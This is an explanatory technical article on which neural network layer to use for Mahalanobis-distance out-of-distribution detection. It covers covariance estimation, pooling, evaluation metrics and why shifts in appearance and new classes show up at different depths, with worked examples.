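# Which network layer to use for Mahalanobis out-of-distribution detection

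## The Mahalanobis score and the question of where to measure it

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from a model's training data. Inputs that resemble the training data are called in-distribution (ID). One widely used method takes the features that a trained neural network computes for an input and measures how far they lie from the features of the training data, using the Mahalanobis distance, which P. C. Mahalanobis introduced in 1936. How well this works depends greatly on which layer the features come from. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, trained a network on chest X-rays that showed no medical devices and then tried to detect X-rays with a pacemaker. At the last hidden layer, the distance was larger for a random pacemaker image than for a random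 image without a device in 57.1% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. At an earlier layer of the same network, the figure was 75.1%.

A system that should abstain on unfamiliar inputs needs a score like this because a classifier can only divide its confidence among the classes it was trained on. It often assigns nearly all of that confidence to one class, even when the image belongs to none of them.

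### Layers and feature vectors

A neural classifier is a chain of functions, each taking the previous one's output as its input. In the notation of Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, the network computes

y = f_L( … f_2( f_1(x) ) … ),

where x is the image, each f is a layer, and y holds one number per class. If one stops the chain after layer ℓ, the intermediate result is a description of the image at that depth. Written as a single list of numbers, it is the feature vector z at depth ℓ. (In image networks most layers put out whole grids of numbers, which one has to condense first, usually by averaging each grid.) Shallow layers lie near the input and deep layers near the output.

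The deepest feature vector feeds the final classification layer. Most papers call its entries the penultimate features, and some refer to the last hidden layer. The final layer does little more than take weighted sums of these features, so they must already contain, in a simple form, whatever the network uses to tell its classes apart. This makes them the natural place to measure a distance, and they are still the default in recent work such as *MahaVar* (2026).

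### Class means, a shared covariance and the score

The score in its usual form comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. It requires no retraining. One runs all N training images through the finished network and records the feature vector of each. Averaging these vectors within class c gives the class mean μ_c. Next one subtracts from every training vector the mean of its own class and computes a single covariance matrix from all the differences together:

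Σ = (1/N) × the sum over all training images of (z − μ_c)(z − μ_c)ᵀ, with c the class of the image.

The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each feature around its class mean, and the other entries record which features vary together. For a new input with feature vector z, the Mahalanobis score is

S(x) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c),

the squared distance to the nearest class mean, scaled by the inverse covariance. With this sign a larger score means a less familiar input; Lee and colleagues put a minus in front, so that high values mean familiar ones.

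Statisticians call this matrix a tied covariance because all classes share it. They share it partly out of necessity. CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs, has 100 classes with 500 training images each, and ResNet-18, a network often trained on it, has 512 penultimate features. A 512 × 512 covariance matrix estimated from 500 images has no inverse, so the score would be undefined if each class had its own matrix. The 50,000 images together are normally enough to estimate an invertible matrix. With only two classes to model, Anthony and Kamnitsas gave each class its own matrix, so their version of the score is not quite the standard one.

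There is also a theoretical reason for the tied form. Suppose that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with its own mean and the common covariance Σ. The log-density of z under class c is then −½ (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c) plus a constant, so the score ranks inputs by their density under the most favourable class. Expanding the product gives three terms:

−½ zᵀΣ⁻¹z + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹z − ½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c.

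The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels when comparing classes. What remains is linear in z, like the softmax layer that ends a standard classifier. The classifier therefore discards a term that grows as z moves away from all the classes at once, while the Mahalanobis score keeps it.

A softmax layer does not force the features below it to be Gaussian, and Lee and colleagues conclude only that they might be. In support, they report that assigning each test image to the nearest class mean by Mahalanobis distance matched the softmax classifier's accuracy on three datasets. More important for the choice of layer, the derivation covers only the penultimate features, because only they feed directly into the softmax layer. At shallower layers, Gaussian features are an extra assumption, and Guglielmo and Masana suspect that its failure there may explain some poor results of Mahalanobis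 scores summed over many layers.

### A worked example

Suppose a network has two features and two classes, A with its mean at (0, 0) and B with its mean at (10, 0). Within each class, the features vary independently, the first with variance 4 and the second with variance 0.25. Two inputs, P at (2, 0) and Q at (0, 2), both lie at Euclidean distance 2 from the mean of A.

The squared Mahalanobis distance to A is 2²/4 = 1 for P and 2²/0.25 = 16 for Q. B is farther away in both cases (16 for P, 41 for Q), so the scores are 1 and 16. If class A is Gaussian, about 61% of its members lie farther out than P by this measure, and about one in 3,000 lies farther out than Q. The scores differ because members of A vary widely in the direction from the class mean to P but very little in the direction to Q.

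If both classes are equally common, a softmax classifier built from the same means and covariance would give odds for A over B of about 1,800 to 1 for P and about 270,000 to 1 for Q. It would therefore assign higher confidence to Q, even though Q is the more unusual input.

Rescaling the space first gives the same scores. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, multiply every feature vector and mean by Σ^(−1/2). After this step, called whitening, the Mahalanobis distance is the Euclidean distance. In this example, whitening divides the first coordinate by 2 and the second by 0.5, so P goes to (1, 0) and Q to (0, 4). Their squared lengths are 1 and 16.

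The Mahalanobis score also accounts for correlations between features. Suppose that two features each have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.9, so that they usually rise and fall together. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally far from a mean at the origin, and each coordinate is one standard deviation from its mean. Yet the first point scores about 1.05 and the second scores 20, because the second point's features move in opposite directions. Lee and colleagues found that, with a 34-layer network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis distance separated CIFAR-10 images from those in another dataset, Tiny ImageNet, better than the Euclidean distance did. The drawback is that a direction with hardly any variance in training gets a very large weight, even if it carries only noise.

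The Mahalanobis score can be computed at any layer. Each layer has its own class means and covariance, so the same photograph may sit where P sits at one layer and where Q sits at another. Raw scores don't show which layer is better, because their scale depends on the number of features. Averaged over the training images, the squared distance to an image's own class mean always equals that number, so a typical value is 64 at a layer with 64 features and 512 at a layer with 512. Comparing layers requires measuring how well each one separates ID from OOD inputs.

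### AUROC and FPR95

Two measures of separation recur in this literature. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input gets a more anomalous score than a random ID input. If four ID images score 1, 2, 3 and 5 and two OOD images score 4 and 6, the OOD image scores higher in seven of the eight pairs, so the AUROC is 87.5%. Random scores give an AUROC of 50% on average, and perfect separation gives 100%. The percentages in the pacemaker case above are AUROCs.

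A working detector also needs a threshold. FPR95 (the false positive rate at 95% true positives) is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as familiar when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. The same improvement can look small in AUROC and large in FPR95. Lee and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and used photographs of house numbers as OOD data. When they added weighted scores from earlier layers to the penultimate layer's score, a method that benchmarks call MDSEns, AUROC rose from 93.9% to 98.4% and FPR95 fell from 45.5% to 8.6%.

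Papers define FPR95 differently. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a large benchmark suite, treats ID inputs as the positive class, which gives the definition just given above. Its successor, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), treats OOD inputs as positive, so FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as OOD when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

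### New appearances and new classes

Inputs can be unfamiliar in different ways. Suppose a classifier is trained on sharp photographs of cats and mice. A blurred photograph of a cat is an example of covariate shift, because the image looks different but the right answer is still one of the training classes. A sharp photograph of a dog is an example of semantic shift, because its class was absent from training. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of images, P(x), while the probability of each label given the image, P(y|x), stays fixed. It defines semantic shift as the case where the training and test data share no labels.

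The line between a new class and a covariate shift is less firm than the formulas suggest. In an example from the same paper, a network trained to separate dogs from vehicles may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles, so a cat could count as either a new class or an unusual-looking animal. Although the pacemaker is a new object, it is a covariate shift by the definition, because the network's task was to say whether an X-ray showed fluid around the lungs, and a pacemaker does not change the answer.

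Benchmarks also divide OOD data into near and far by how closely they resemble the training data, but each benchmark sets its own boundary. Yang, Wang and colleagues call a set near-OOD if it differs from the training set only in its classes, and far-OOD if its images also look obviously different. When the training set is CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues sort by image content, so other photographs of objects are near and digits, textures and scenes are far. For ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, they found closeness of meaning too ambiguous and sorted the OOD sets by how hard they were for existing detectors, so near-OOD data are harder there by construction. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) uses several benchmarks, including a medical one in which the near-OOD images for one collection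 of tissue slides come from other domains of the same collection. "Near" can therefore mean new classes in a familiar style on one benchmark and a new style on another.

A greater difficulty for any claim about depth is that many OOD datasets contain both kinds of shift. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists handwritten digits among the semantic shifts for a network trained on ImageNet. The digits are new classes, but they are also white strokes on a black background, so a detector could reject them all by appearance alone. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky find subtler cases even in hand-picked collections, where a different source or collection procedure affects how the images look. For a cleaner test, they assembled 31,807 images from 637 classes outside ImageNet-1K, all gathered by ImageNet's own procedure. They then compared these with artistic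 renditions of the training classes, matching groups of images by their distance from the training data in the features of an independent network. At equal distance, recent detectors responded more strongly to the change of style than to the new classes. A shallow layer may therefore score well on a dataset of new classes because of how the images look. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) accepts that the shifts are mixed and grades every test image on two eight-level scales, one for each kind of shift.

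A high score also doesn't distinguish new classes from changes in the images' appearance. *A Shared Encoder Is Not a Shared Task* (2026) describes a test with five known classes of CIFAR-10, in which some batches of images contained new classes and others had altered colours and lighting. Standard scores, including the Mahalanobis score, separated the new-class batches from clean ones with AUROCs of 94% to 100%, but separated them from the altered batches with AUROCs of only 50% to 57%, which is close to guessing.

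### The working rule

A common rule of thumb is that shallow or middle layers are best for detecting changes of appearance, and deep layers are best for detecting new classes. If this is true, the choice of layer determines which kind of shift a detector is good at detecting. The hypothesis is plausible because early layers respond to edges and textures and late layers respond to whatever distinguishes the classes, but the evidence for it is uneven.

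In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, Guglielmo and Masana found that early layers looked promising for detecting corrupted images, while the best layers for detecting new classes were, on average, towards the end. However, they used a different score, computed from the overall size of a layer's activations, and they used the OOD data to identify the best layer. The original Mahalanobis experiments fit this pattern less well. Lee and colleagues often got better separation from shallower features than from the final ones on Tiny ImageNet and a set of scene photographs, although both contain new classes. Those images may also differ from CIFAR-10 in appearance, in which case the result is not a counterexample, but we can't tell from the AUROC alone. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) reports that in most of the architectures it examines, the best single layer is near the end and early layers generally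 do worse. *TrustMix* (2026) reports that in deeper networks, averaging Mahalanobis distances over several blocks gives a better signal than using the last layer alone.

Krumpl and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison across domains. They fitted weights to the Mahalanobis scores of four successive blocks of a network, separately for each OOD dataset. Shallow blocks got the most weight for some shifts in tissue slides, intermediate blocks for some in surgical video, and deeper blocks for ImageNet. These results agree with the rule, but the best weights also differed between SSB-hard and NINCO, two near-OOD sets for ImageNet that both consist of new classes.

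## How a layer's activations become one distance

Papers differ in how they condense a layer's output, estimate the covariance and scale the features. These choices can change the AUROC as much as switching layers does, so their effects are easily mistaken for effects of depth.

### From a feature map to a vector

A convolutional layer puts out a feature map, which is a stack of grids with one grid per channel. Each channel responds to a learned pattern, and its grid records how strongly the pattern appears at each position. In a standard ResNet-18 that receives images of 224 × 224 pixels, the first group of blocks produces 64 channels of 56 × 56 cells and the last produces 512 channels of 7 × 7. Lee and colleagues average each grid over all its positions, a step called global average pooling:

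z_m = (1/HW) × the sum over all positions (i, j) of h_m(i, j),

where h_m is the grid of channel m, with H rows and W columns. At the first group of blocks this turns 200,704 numbers into 64, and at the last it turns 25,088 into 512. The training images then supply the class means and a covariance matrix of size 64 × 64 or 512 × 512. One inverts the matrix once and stores it, so scoring a new image takes only a few subtractions and multiplications.

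The term "layer" is imprecise because each block chains several operations, including convolutions, normalisations and ReLUs (which set negative values to zero), and one can read the features after any of them. Anthony and Kamnitsas read them after every operation and found that detection generally improved after a ReLU.

### What averaging discards

If an artefact covers 5% of a channel's grid, raises the activation there by 2 and leaves the other cells alone, the channel mean rises by only 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. If this mean is uncorrelated with those of the other channels, the artefact adds an average of 4 to the squared distance when the mean's standard deviation across training images is 0.05, but only 0.25 when it is 0.2. With 64 uncorrelated Gaussian features, the squared distances of ordinary images average 64 and have a standard deviation of about 11, so neither change would stand out.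 An artefact that moved all 64 channel means by two standard deviations would add 256, which would be easy to detect. After averaging, a small artefact is therefore detectable if it disturbs many channels, or a few that vary very little.

Averaging also loses the arrangement of the activations. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example from text, where a model computes one vector per token (a word or part of a word) and the usual detector averages them. Each ID sequence has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while each OOD sequence has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds average to roughly (0, 0), so no distance computed from the average can separate them. AP-OOD replaces the plain average with learned weighted averages. On a model trained to summarise news, its mean FPR95 over four OOD datasets was 4.7%, compared with 39.7% for the Mahalanobis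 score. The method also learns its own directions in place of the inverse covariance, so the change in pooling may not explain all of the improvement.

For images, one can keep more information about the grid than the mean alone without keeping every cell. *DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) adds a multiple of each channel's standard deviation over the grid to that channel's mean. For Swin-B, an image transformer trained on ImageNet, this lowered average FPR95 on five far-OOD datasets from 69.1% to 37.2%. Using each channel's maximum instead of its mean lowered it only to 66.7%. These tests used the distance to the nearest training features, not the Mahalanobis distance, but both scores start from the same averaged vector.

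### More features than images

Averaging over small windows and keeping each average as a separate feature also preserves some of the arrangement. Camila González and colleagues did this in 2021 for a network that outlines lesions in lung scans, halving the grid repeatedly until fewer than 10,000 features remained. A covariance matrix for 10,000 features has about 50 million distinct entries, but medical datasets often contain only a few hundred scans.

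If the number of training points n is no larger than the number of features d, the training data have no variance in some directions, so the covariance matrix has no inverse. This is the case for the single CIFAR-100 classes in the previous section. A common substitute, the pseudoinverse, gives these directions zero weight, so an input that differs from the training data only in these directions scores as in-distribution.

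Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, isolated the effect of sample size on the covariance estimate. They fine-tuned a text model with 768 features on five examples per class, then kept the model fixed and computed the covariance from different numbers of training points. With the same features, the AUROC rose from 85.0% using 60 points to 98.9% using about 30,000. Most of the gain came within the first 400 points, which were too few for the covariance matrix to have an inverse.

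Having somewhat more images than features is not enough either. With n training images and d features, the training images have an average squared distance of d from their own class mean. New images from the same distribution lie farther out because the covariance was fitted only to the training images. For Gaussian features, their average squared distance is larger by a factor of about n/(n − d). With 2,000 features, this factor is 1.67 for 5,000 training images and 1.11 for 20,000, so a typical new ID image has an (unsquared) distance of 58 or 47, respectively.

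Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, simulated these two cases and found much the same, with an outlier having to lie beyond about 62 or 50 to be recognisable. In a harder simulation with two classes, 2,000 features and 1,000 training points per class, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC fell to about 50%, while a detector based on the local density of points stayed above 80% on the same data.

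This affects comparisons of depth, because a ResNet has more channels in its deep layers. With 1,000 training images, the inflation factor n/(n − d) is 1.07 at a layer with 64 channels but 2.05 at one with 512. Inflating all distances equally would not change their ranking, but the estimated inverse covariance is also noisier at the wide layer and gives too much weight to directions in which the training images happened to vary little. When data are scarce, a shallow layer may therefore perform better partly because its covariance matrix is smaller.

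The usual remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix I:

Σ_shrunk = (1 − α) Σ + α (tr Σ / d) I,

where tr Σ is the sum of the variances and α lies between 0 and 1. This raises the smallest variances towards the average, so the matrix always has an inverse. Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf derived a formula that sets α from the data, and *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) uses it with a shared covariance. In the five-example setting, Talur and colleagues raised the AUROC from 85.1% to 94.4% with a fixed α of 0.1. On another dataset, where they had 1,500 points for the same 768 features, shrinkage made no difference (96.1% with or without it).

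### Reducing the features: results on liver scans

Principal component analysis (PCA) shortens the vector instead. It finds the directions u_i in which the features vary independently, together with the variance λ_i along each. In these terms, as Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, write it, the squared distance to a class mean is

the sum over i of (u_iᵀ(z − μ_c))² / λ_i.

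PCA keeps the directions with the largest variances and drops the rest, which are the ones that the Mahalanobis distance weights most heavily.

*Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Woodland, Patel and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways to reduce the dimensionality of a layer's features, using four networks that outline the liver in medical scans. The features come from the bottleneck, the most compressed layer in the middle of each network. The paper counts a scan as OOD if the network outlined the liver poorly, meaning that the Dice coefficient, a standard measure of overlap with the reference outline, was below 95% (80% for one network).

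Without any reduction of the activations, the method failed. For a network trained on 337 magnetic resonance (MRI) scans, inverting the covariance matrix took 2.6 hours and the result filled 75.5 gigabytes, which implies roughly 100,000 features at eight bytes per entry. The average distance was about 1,200 for training scans and about 1.5 billion for test scans, whether the network had outlined them well or badly. This is probably because every new scan differs from the training scans in directions where those 337 scans have almost no variance.

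The table gives AUROCs in percent for the Mahalanobis distance. UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) is a nonlinear method that maps points to a few dimensions and is designed to keep neighbouring points close together.

| Network and number of training scans | OOD test scans | No reduction | Average pooling | PCA | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin UNETR, 337 MRI | 14 of 27 | 48 | 82 | 93 | 77 |
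| Swin UNETR, 371 MRI | 7 of 352 | 53 | 64 | 85 | 68 |
| nnU-Net, 371 MRI | 349 of 352 | 69 | 85 | 96 | 82 |
| nnU-Net, 2,840 CT | 22 of 248 | 41 | 59 | 56 | 68 |

PCA did best on the three MRI networks, and UMAP did best on the computed tomography (CT) network. The figures somewhat overstate performance, because Woodland and colleagues report each method at the setting that did best on the test scans, and the best number of principal components ranged from 8 to 256. The 96% is also based on only three ID scans.

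They pooled only over windows at most four cells wide, so the first network's pooled vectors still had thousands of features for 337 scans. Replacing the Mahalanobis distance with a nearest-neighbour distance, which needs no covariance, raised the AUROC on that network from 48% to 87% without reduction, and from 82% to 94% with average pooling. Much of the apparent weakness of the layer, or of pooling, therefore came from estimating the covariance poorly.

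Dropping directions can also make an unusual point look normal. In the worked example of the previous section, the first feature accounts for 94% of the variance within a class. Keeping only that feature would lower the score of the unusual point Q from 16 to 0. *ReMaD* (2026) more cautiously keeps 99% of the variance, a threshold chosen from the training data alone. But even the last few percent can matter. Janiak and colleagues recomputed the score with only the highest-variance or only the lowest-variance directions, and for one vision transformer the best detection came mainly from the low-variance directions.

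### Shared covariance and feature length

If each class has enough images, a separate covariance matrix per class can capture differences in shape between classes, but it does not consistently beat a shared one. Maciejewski and colleagues compared the two on the 2,048 averaged features of a ResNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10. With CIFAR-100 as OOD data, the AUROC was 85.9% with one covariance per class and 78.2% with a shared one. With house numbers, the shared covariance was slightly ahead, at 91.1% against 89.3%. Plain Euclidean distance beat both in each case. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that, for related Gaussian models, ignoring correlations worked better on near-OOD data than using a shared covariance, regardless of how many principal components were kept.

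A shared covariance fits especially badly when feature vectors differ greatly in length. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found that vector lengths in one ImageNet model, SwinV2-B, varied strongly both between and within classes. Long vectors received high scores and short ones low scores, whether the image was ID or OOD, so OOD images with short vectors were mistaken for ID. The paper's solution is to divide every vector by its length before estimating anything, so that (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8). This lowered FPR95 from 41.6% to 26.7% for SwinV2-B, and from 42.5% to 34.9% on average over 44 models, but raised it from 25.7% to 28.3% for a vision transformer whose vector lengths did not have this problem.

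Janiak and colleagues make the normalization adjustable by dividing each feature vector by its length raised to a power β. A β of 0 leaves the features unchanged, and a β of 1 gives them all the same length. They choose β using only in-distribution data, and the best value depends on the model and the dataset.

Müller and Hein tested normalisation on penultimate features, and it may not help equally at every depth. For example, if the length of a shallow feature vector reflects the image's contrast, normalising could remove the change that the detector is meant to find.

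### Class token or patch tokens

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, typically 196, and carries one vector per patch, called a token, through all its layers instead of channel grids. It usually adds a class token that corresponds to no patch and gathers information from the whole image. *Leveraging Registers in Vision Transformers for Robust Adaptation* (2025) describes the usual feature vector as either the class token or the mean of the patch tokens. In the standard design, only the class token reaches the classifier, but *ViTGuard* (2024) notes that networks built to classify from averaged patch tokens perform about as well.

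For OOD detection, a vision transformer's class token and the average of its patch tokens measure different things. Averaging the patch tokens dilutes a local artefact, just as averaging a convolutional feature map does, whereas the class token collects whatever the network has learned to attend to. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) reports that in some networks a few patch tokens become abnormally large partway through, lose the content of their own patch and hold information about the whole image instead. In the network examined there, this happened around the sixth layer. If one of 196 tokens is ten times as long as the others, it makes up about 5% of the total length instead of 0.5%, so what the average represents can change between two neighbouring layers. The tokens usually have the same number of features at every depth (768 in a common size), so the covariance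 matrix is the same size at every layer.

### Putting layers on a common scale

Adding the raw scores of several layers gives the widest ones the most influence. Suppose the features are Gaussian, one layer has 64 of them and another has 512, and the two scores vary independently. The squared distances of ID inputs then have standard deviations of about 11 and 32, and their sum has a standard deviation of about 34. An input that lies five standard deviations above the average at the narrow layer and exactly at the average at the wide one exceeds the average sum by 57, which is only 1.7 standard deviations.

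Subtracting each layer's mean score and dividing by its standard deviation before summing, as Anthony and Kamnitsas do, makes the same input stand out by 3.5. They compute the mean and standard deviation from the training images. An error in the mean doesn't affect the ranking, because it shifts every input's total equally, but an error in the standard deviation changes how much each layer counts. When data are scarce, held-out ID images give a safer estimate, because the scores of training images vary less than those of new ones.

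## Why appearance changes fade with depth and new classes emerge with it

Three effects could together explain why shallow layers are better for detecting changes of appearance and deep layers are better for detecting new classes. A layer can discard the features that a change of appearance affects. In a wide layer, the ordinary variation of many other features can mask the change. A nonlinear layer can expose a new class that the means and covariance of earlier features do not reveal. The derivations below assume that the class means and covariance are known exactly, and real layers meet their other assumptions only roughly.

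### How a layer can erase a shift

Suppose that a new scanner adds the same vector δ to the features of every image. Relative to the covariance Σ at that layer, this shift has squared size δᵀΣ⁻¹δ. Suppose also that the next layer is linear, so it multiplies each feature vector by a matrix W, whose rows we take to be linearly independent. The shift becomes Wδ, the covariance becomes WΣWᵀ, and the squared size cannot grow:

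(Wδ)ᵀ(WΣWᵀ)⁻¹(Wδ) ≤ δᵀΣ⁻¹δ.

Whitening the features shows why. Let u = Σ^(−1/2)δ be the whitened shift and let A = WΣ^(1/2). Then Wδ = Au and WΣWᵀ = AAᵀ, so the left side is

uᵀAᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹Au = uᵀPu, with P = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹A.

P is symmetric and P² = P, so it is an orthogonal projection, which keeps the part of u in the span of A's rows and removes the rest. The left side is |Pu|² and the right side is |u|², so the left is at most the right, because an orthogonal projection never makes a vector longer.

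If W is invertible, the layer drops no features and P is the identity. Rotating, stretching or mixing the features then doesn't change the Mahalanobis distance. The same argument applies to a single input, with z − μ_c in place of δ. The distance to each class mean cannot grow, so the score cannot grow either.

For example, the two features from the first section have variances 4 and 0.25, so a shift of (0, 2) has a squared size of 16. If the next layer outputs only the sum of the two features, the shift becomes 2 and the variance 4.25, so the squared size falls to 2²/4.25 ≈ 0.94. If it outputs only the first feature, the shift disappears. Only the first feature separates the two classes in that example, so this layer would erase the shift without harming classification. The usual training objective neither forces a network to discard features that are irrelevant to the labels nor rewards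 it for keeping them.

The final classification layer of a real network shows such a loss. For any one class, many of the layer's weights are close to zero, so the corresponding features hardly affect the class output. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) examined one ImageNet class and the images of unknown classes that a large transformer most confidently assigned to it. The feature vectors of the unknown images looked different from those of the known ones, yet the average class output was 8.96 for known images and 8.14 for unknown ones. A score that also compared the features with their class averages, both before and after weighting, gave 0.65 for known images and 0.37 for unknown ones. The two scales are not directly comparable, but the example shows that a layer can suppress evidence of a new class as well as a change of appearance.

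### How extra features bury a shift

The inequality limits the distance, but the AUROC also depends on how much the scores of ID inputs vary. Suppose a layer has M Gaussian features and we score each ID input by its squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean of its own class. The score is then a sum of M squared standard normal variables, so it has mean M and variance 2M. If OOD inputs have the same covariance but their mean is shifted by a Mahalanobis distance of Δ, their score has mean M + Δ² and variance 2M + 4Δ².

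The difference between a random OOD score and a random ID score therefore has mean Δ² and variance 4M + 4Δ². The AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive, and treating it as normal gives

AUROC ≈ Φ(Δ² / √(4M + 4Δ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

With Δ² = 20 and M = 64, the fraction is 20/√336 ≈ 1.09 and the AUROC is about 86%. With the same shift and M = 512, the fraction is 20/√2128 ≈ 0.43 and the AUROC falls to about 67%, because the 448 additional features add variation but no signal. Getting back to 86% would require a Δ² of about 52.

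Convolutional networks usually widen with depth. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Softmax*, list 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels for the four main stages of ResNet-50. Dilution is therefore a reason to prefer shallow layers in convolutional networks, but not in vision transformers, whose width usually stays the same. Even in convolutional networks, this reason applies only when each channel's grid is averaged. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, kept every grid cell as a separate feature, and the feature vectors in their CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 shrank from 8,192 features at the fifth of eight layers to 512 at the last.

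Because of dilution, discarding features can also improve detection. If a linear layer reduced 512 features to 64 and kept the whole shift of Δ² = 20, every distance would stay the same or fall, but the AUROC would rise from 67% to 86%.

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found dilution in a network trained on CIFAR-100. They split the score into contributions from independent directions. On average, CIFAR-10 images lay farther out than CIFAR-100 images in the 120 directions with the largest variance, but about equally far out in the others. The paper's remedy, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts from the original score the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data regardless of class. In directions where the classes share a mean, the two distances nearly cancel. The relative distance raised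 the AUROC from 75.0% to 81.1%, and from 83.1% to 100% in a simulation where only one feature carried signal.

The CIFAR-10 images belong to new classes, so dilution can affect new classes as well as changes of appearance. The signal can also lie outside the high-variance directions. In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) detected house numbers almost entirely from low-variance directions.

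Using fewer features does not reliably help either. *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports that shortening the feature vectors by max pooling did not improve Mahalanobis detection on chest X-rays. The paper attributes this to the features fitting a Gaussian poorly, though max pooling may also have removed some of the signal.

### How a later layer can expose a new class

The projection inequality holds only for linear layers. A nonlinear layer can increase the distance, even from nothing. Consider three inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃, each equal to +1 or −1. In training, their product is always +1, which leaves four equally common points:

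(1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1).

For simplicity, we treat these as a single class. In the new class the product is always −1, so its four points are the negatives of the training points. Both groups have mean zero, variance 1 for each input and no covariance between inputs. Every point therefore has squared distance 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and the AUROC is 50%. No linear layer can improve on this, because a point and its negative are always equally far from a mean of zero.

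A later unit that computes the product separates the groups completely. It takes only three ReLUs to build one. With s = x₁ + x₂ + x₃, let

p = ReLU(s + 3) − 2 ReLU(s + 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 1) − 1.

In training s is 3 or −1, and p is 1 in both cases. In the new class s is 1 or −3, and p is −1. If noise gives p a standard deviation of 0.1 across the training inputs, the new class lies 20 standard deviations away, which adds 400 to the squared distance. (Without any noise, p would have no variance in training, and a pseudoinverse would give zero weight to the one feature that matters.)

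The later layer only rearranges information already in the input, so that a detector using just a mean and a covariance can find the new class. A more flexible detector could have found it from the original inputs. The example doesn't show that ordinary training produces such a unit. A unit with the same value for every training input can't help tell the training classes apart, so training would have to produce it as a by-product of something else.

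There is better evidence for a simpler explanation, that deep units respond to parts of the known classes and a new object activates fewer of them. Dietterich and Guyer (2022) argue in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that deep detectors mostly detect this absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, about 10 units had activations above 1 for images of those classes, compared with about 6 for images of the other four.

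In a second experiment, they trained a network on eight kinds of object and tested it on seven others. To find the features that depend on the object, they blurred it and recorded which activations changed. Across 857 images of new classes, nearly all the variation in the novelty score, which was the largest class output, came from features whose activation normally signals a known object. This also matters for the Mahalanobis distance because images of new classes, with fewer active units, tend to lie near the centre of the feature space, between the clusters of the known classes. However, Rabinowitz and colleagues point out that some networks give unknown images longer feature vectors than known ones.

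A point at the centre stands out more when the clusters are tighter. Suppose each class mean lies at distance 3 from the centre and features vary within a class with a standard deviation of 1. A new class centred there has Δ² = 9, which gives an AUROC of about 58% at a layer with 512 features. If training shrinks the standard deviation to 0.3, Δ² rises to 100 and the AUROC to about 98%. Late layers tend to tighten clusters in this way.

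### What changes along a real network

In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus examined which image patches most strongly activate the units of a network trained on ImageNet. The patches shared corners and combinations of edges and colours in the second layer, and textures such as meshes in the third. In the fourth and fifth layers they showed dog faces, birds' legs and whole objects. A change of colour or texture therefore directly affects many shallow units, but a new animal with familiar fur and outlines may produce ordinary activations until later layers combine these features into parts.

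Late layers also compress the features. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained a linear probe (a linear classifier) on the features of each layer. The probe reached 95% of the network's final accuracy at layer 7 of 19 in a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, and at layer 20 of 34 in a ResNet-34. They call the remaining layers the tunnel. These layers add little accuracy, but they pull each class's features together and push the classes apart. In the VGG-19, the number of directions with non-negligible variance falls to about the number of classes.

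They then trained new probes to recognise ten classes from CIFAR-100, which the network had never seen. In most experiments, accuracy was highest at the last layer before the tunnel and fell within the tunnel. This supports the idea that late layers discard distinctions that the training labels do not require. However, probe accuracy measures how well the features work for another classification task, which the paper calls out-of-distribution performance, not how well a detector flags unfamiliar images.

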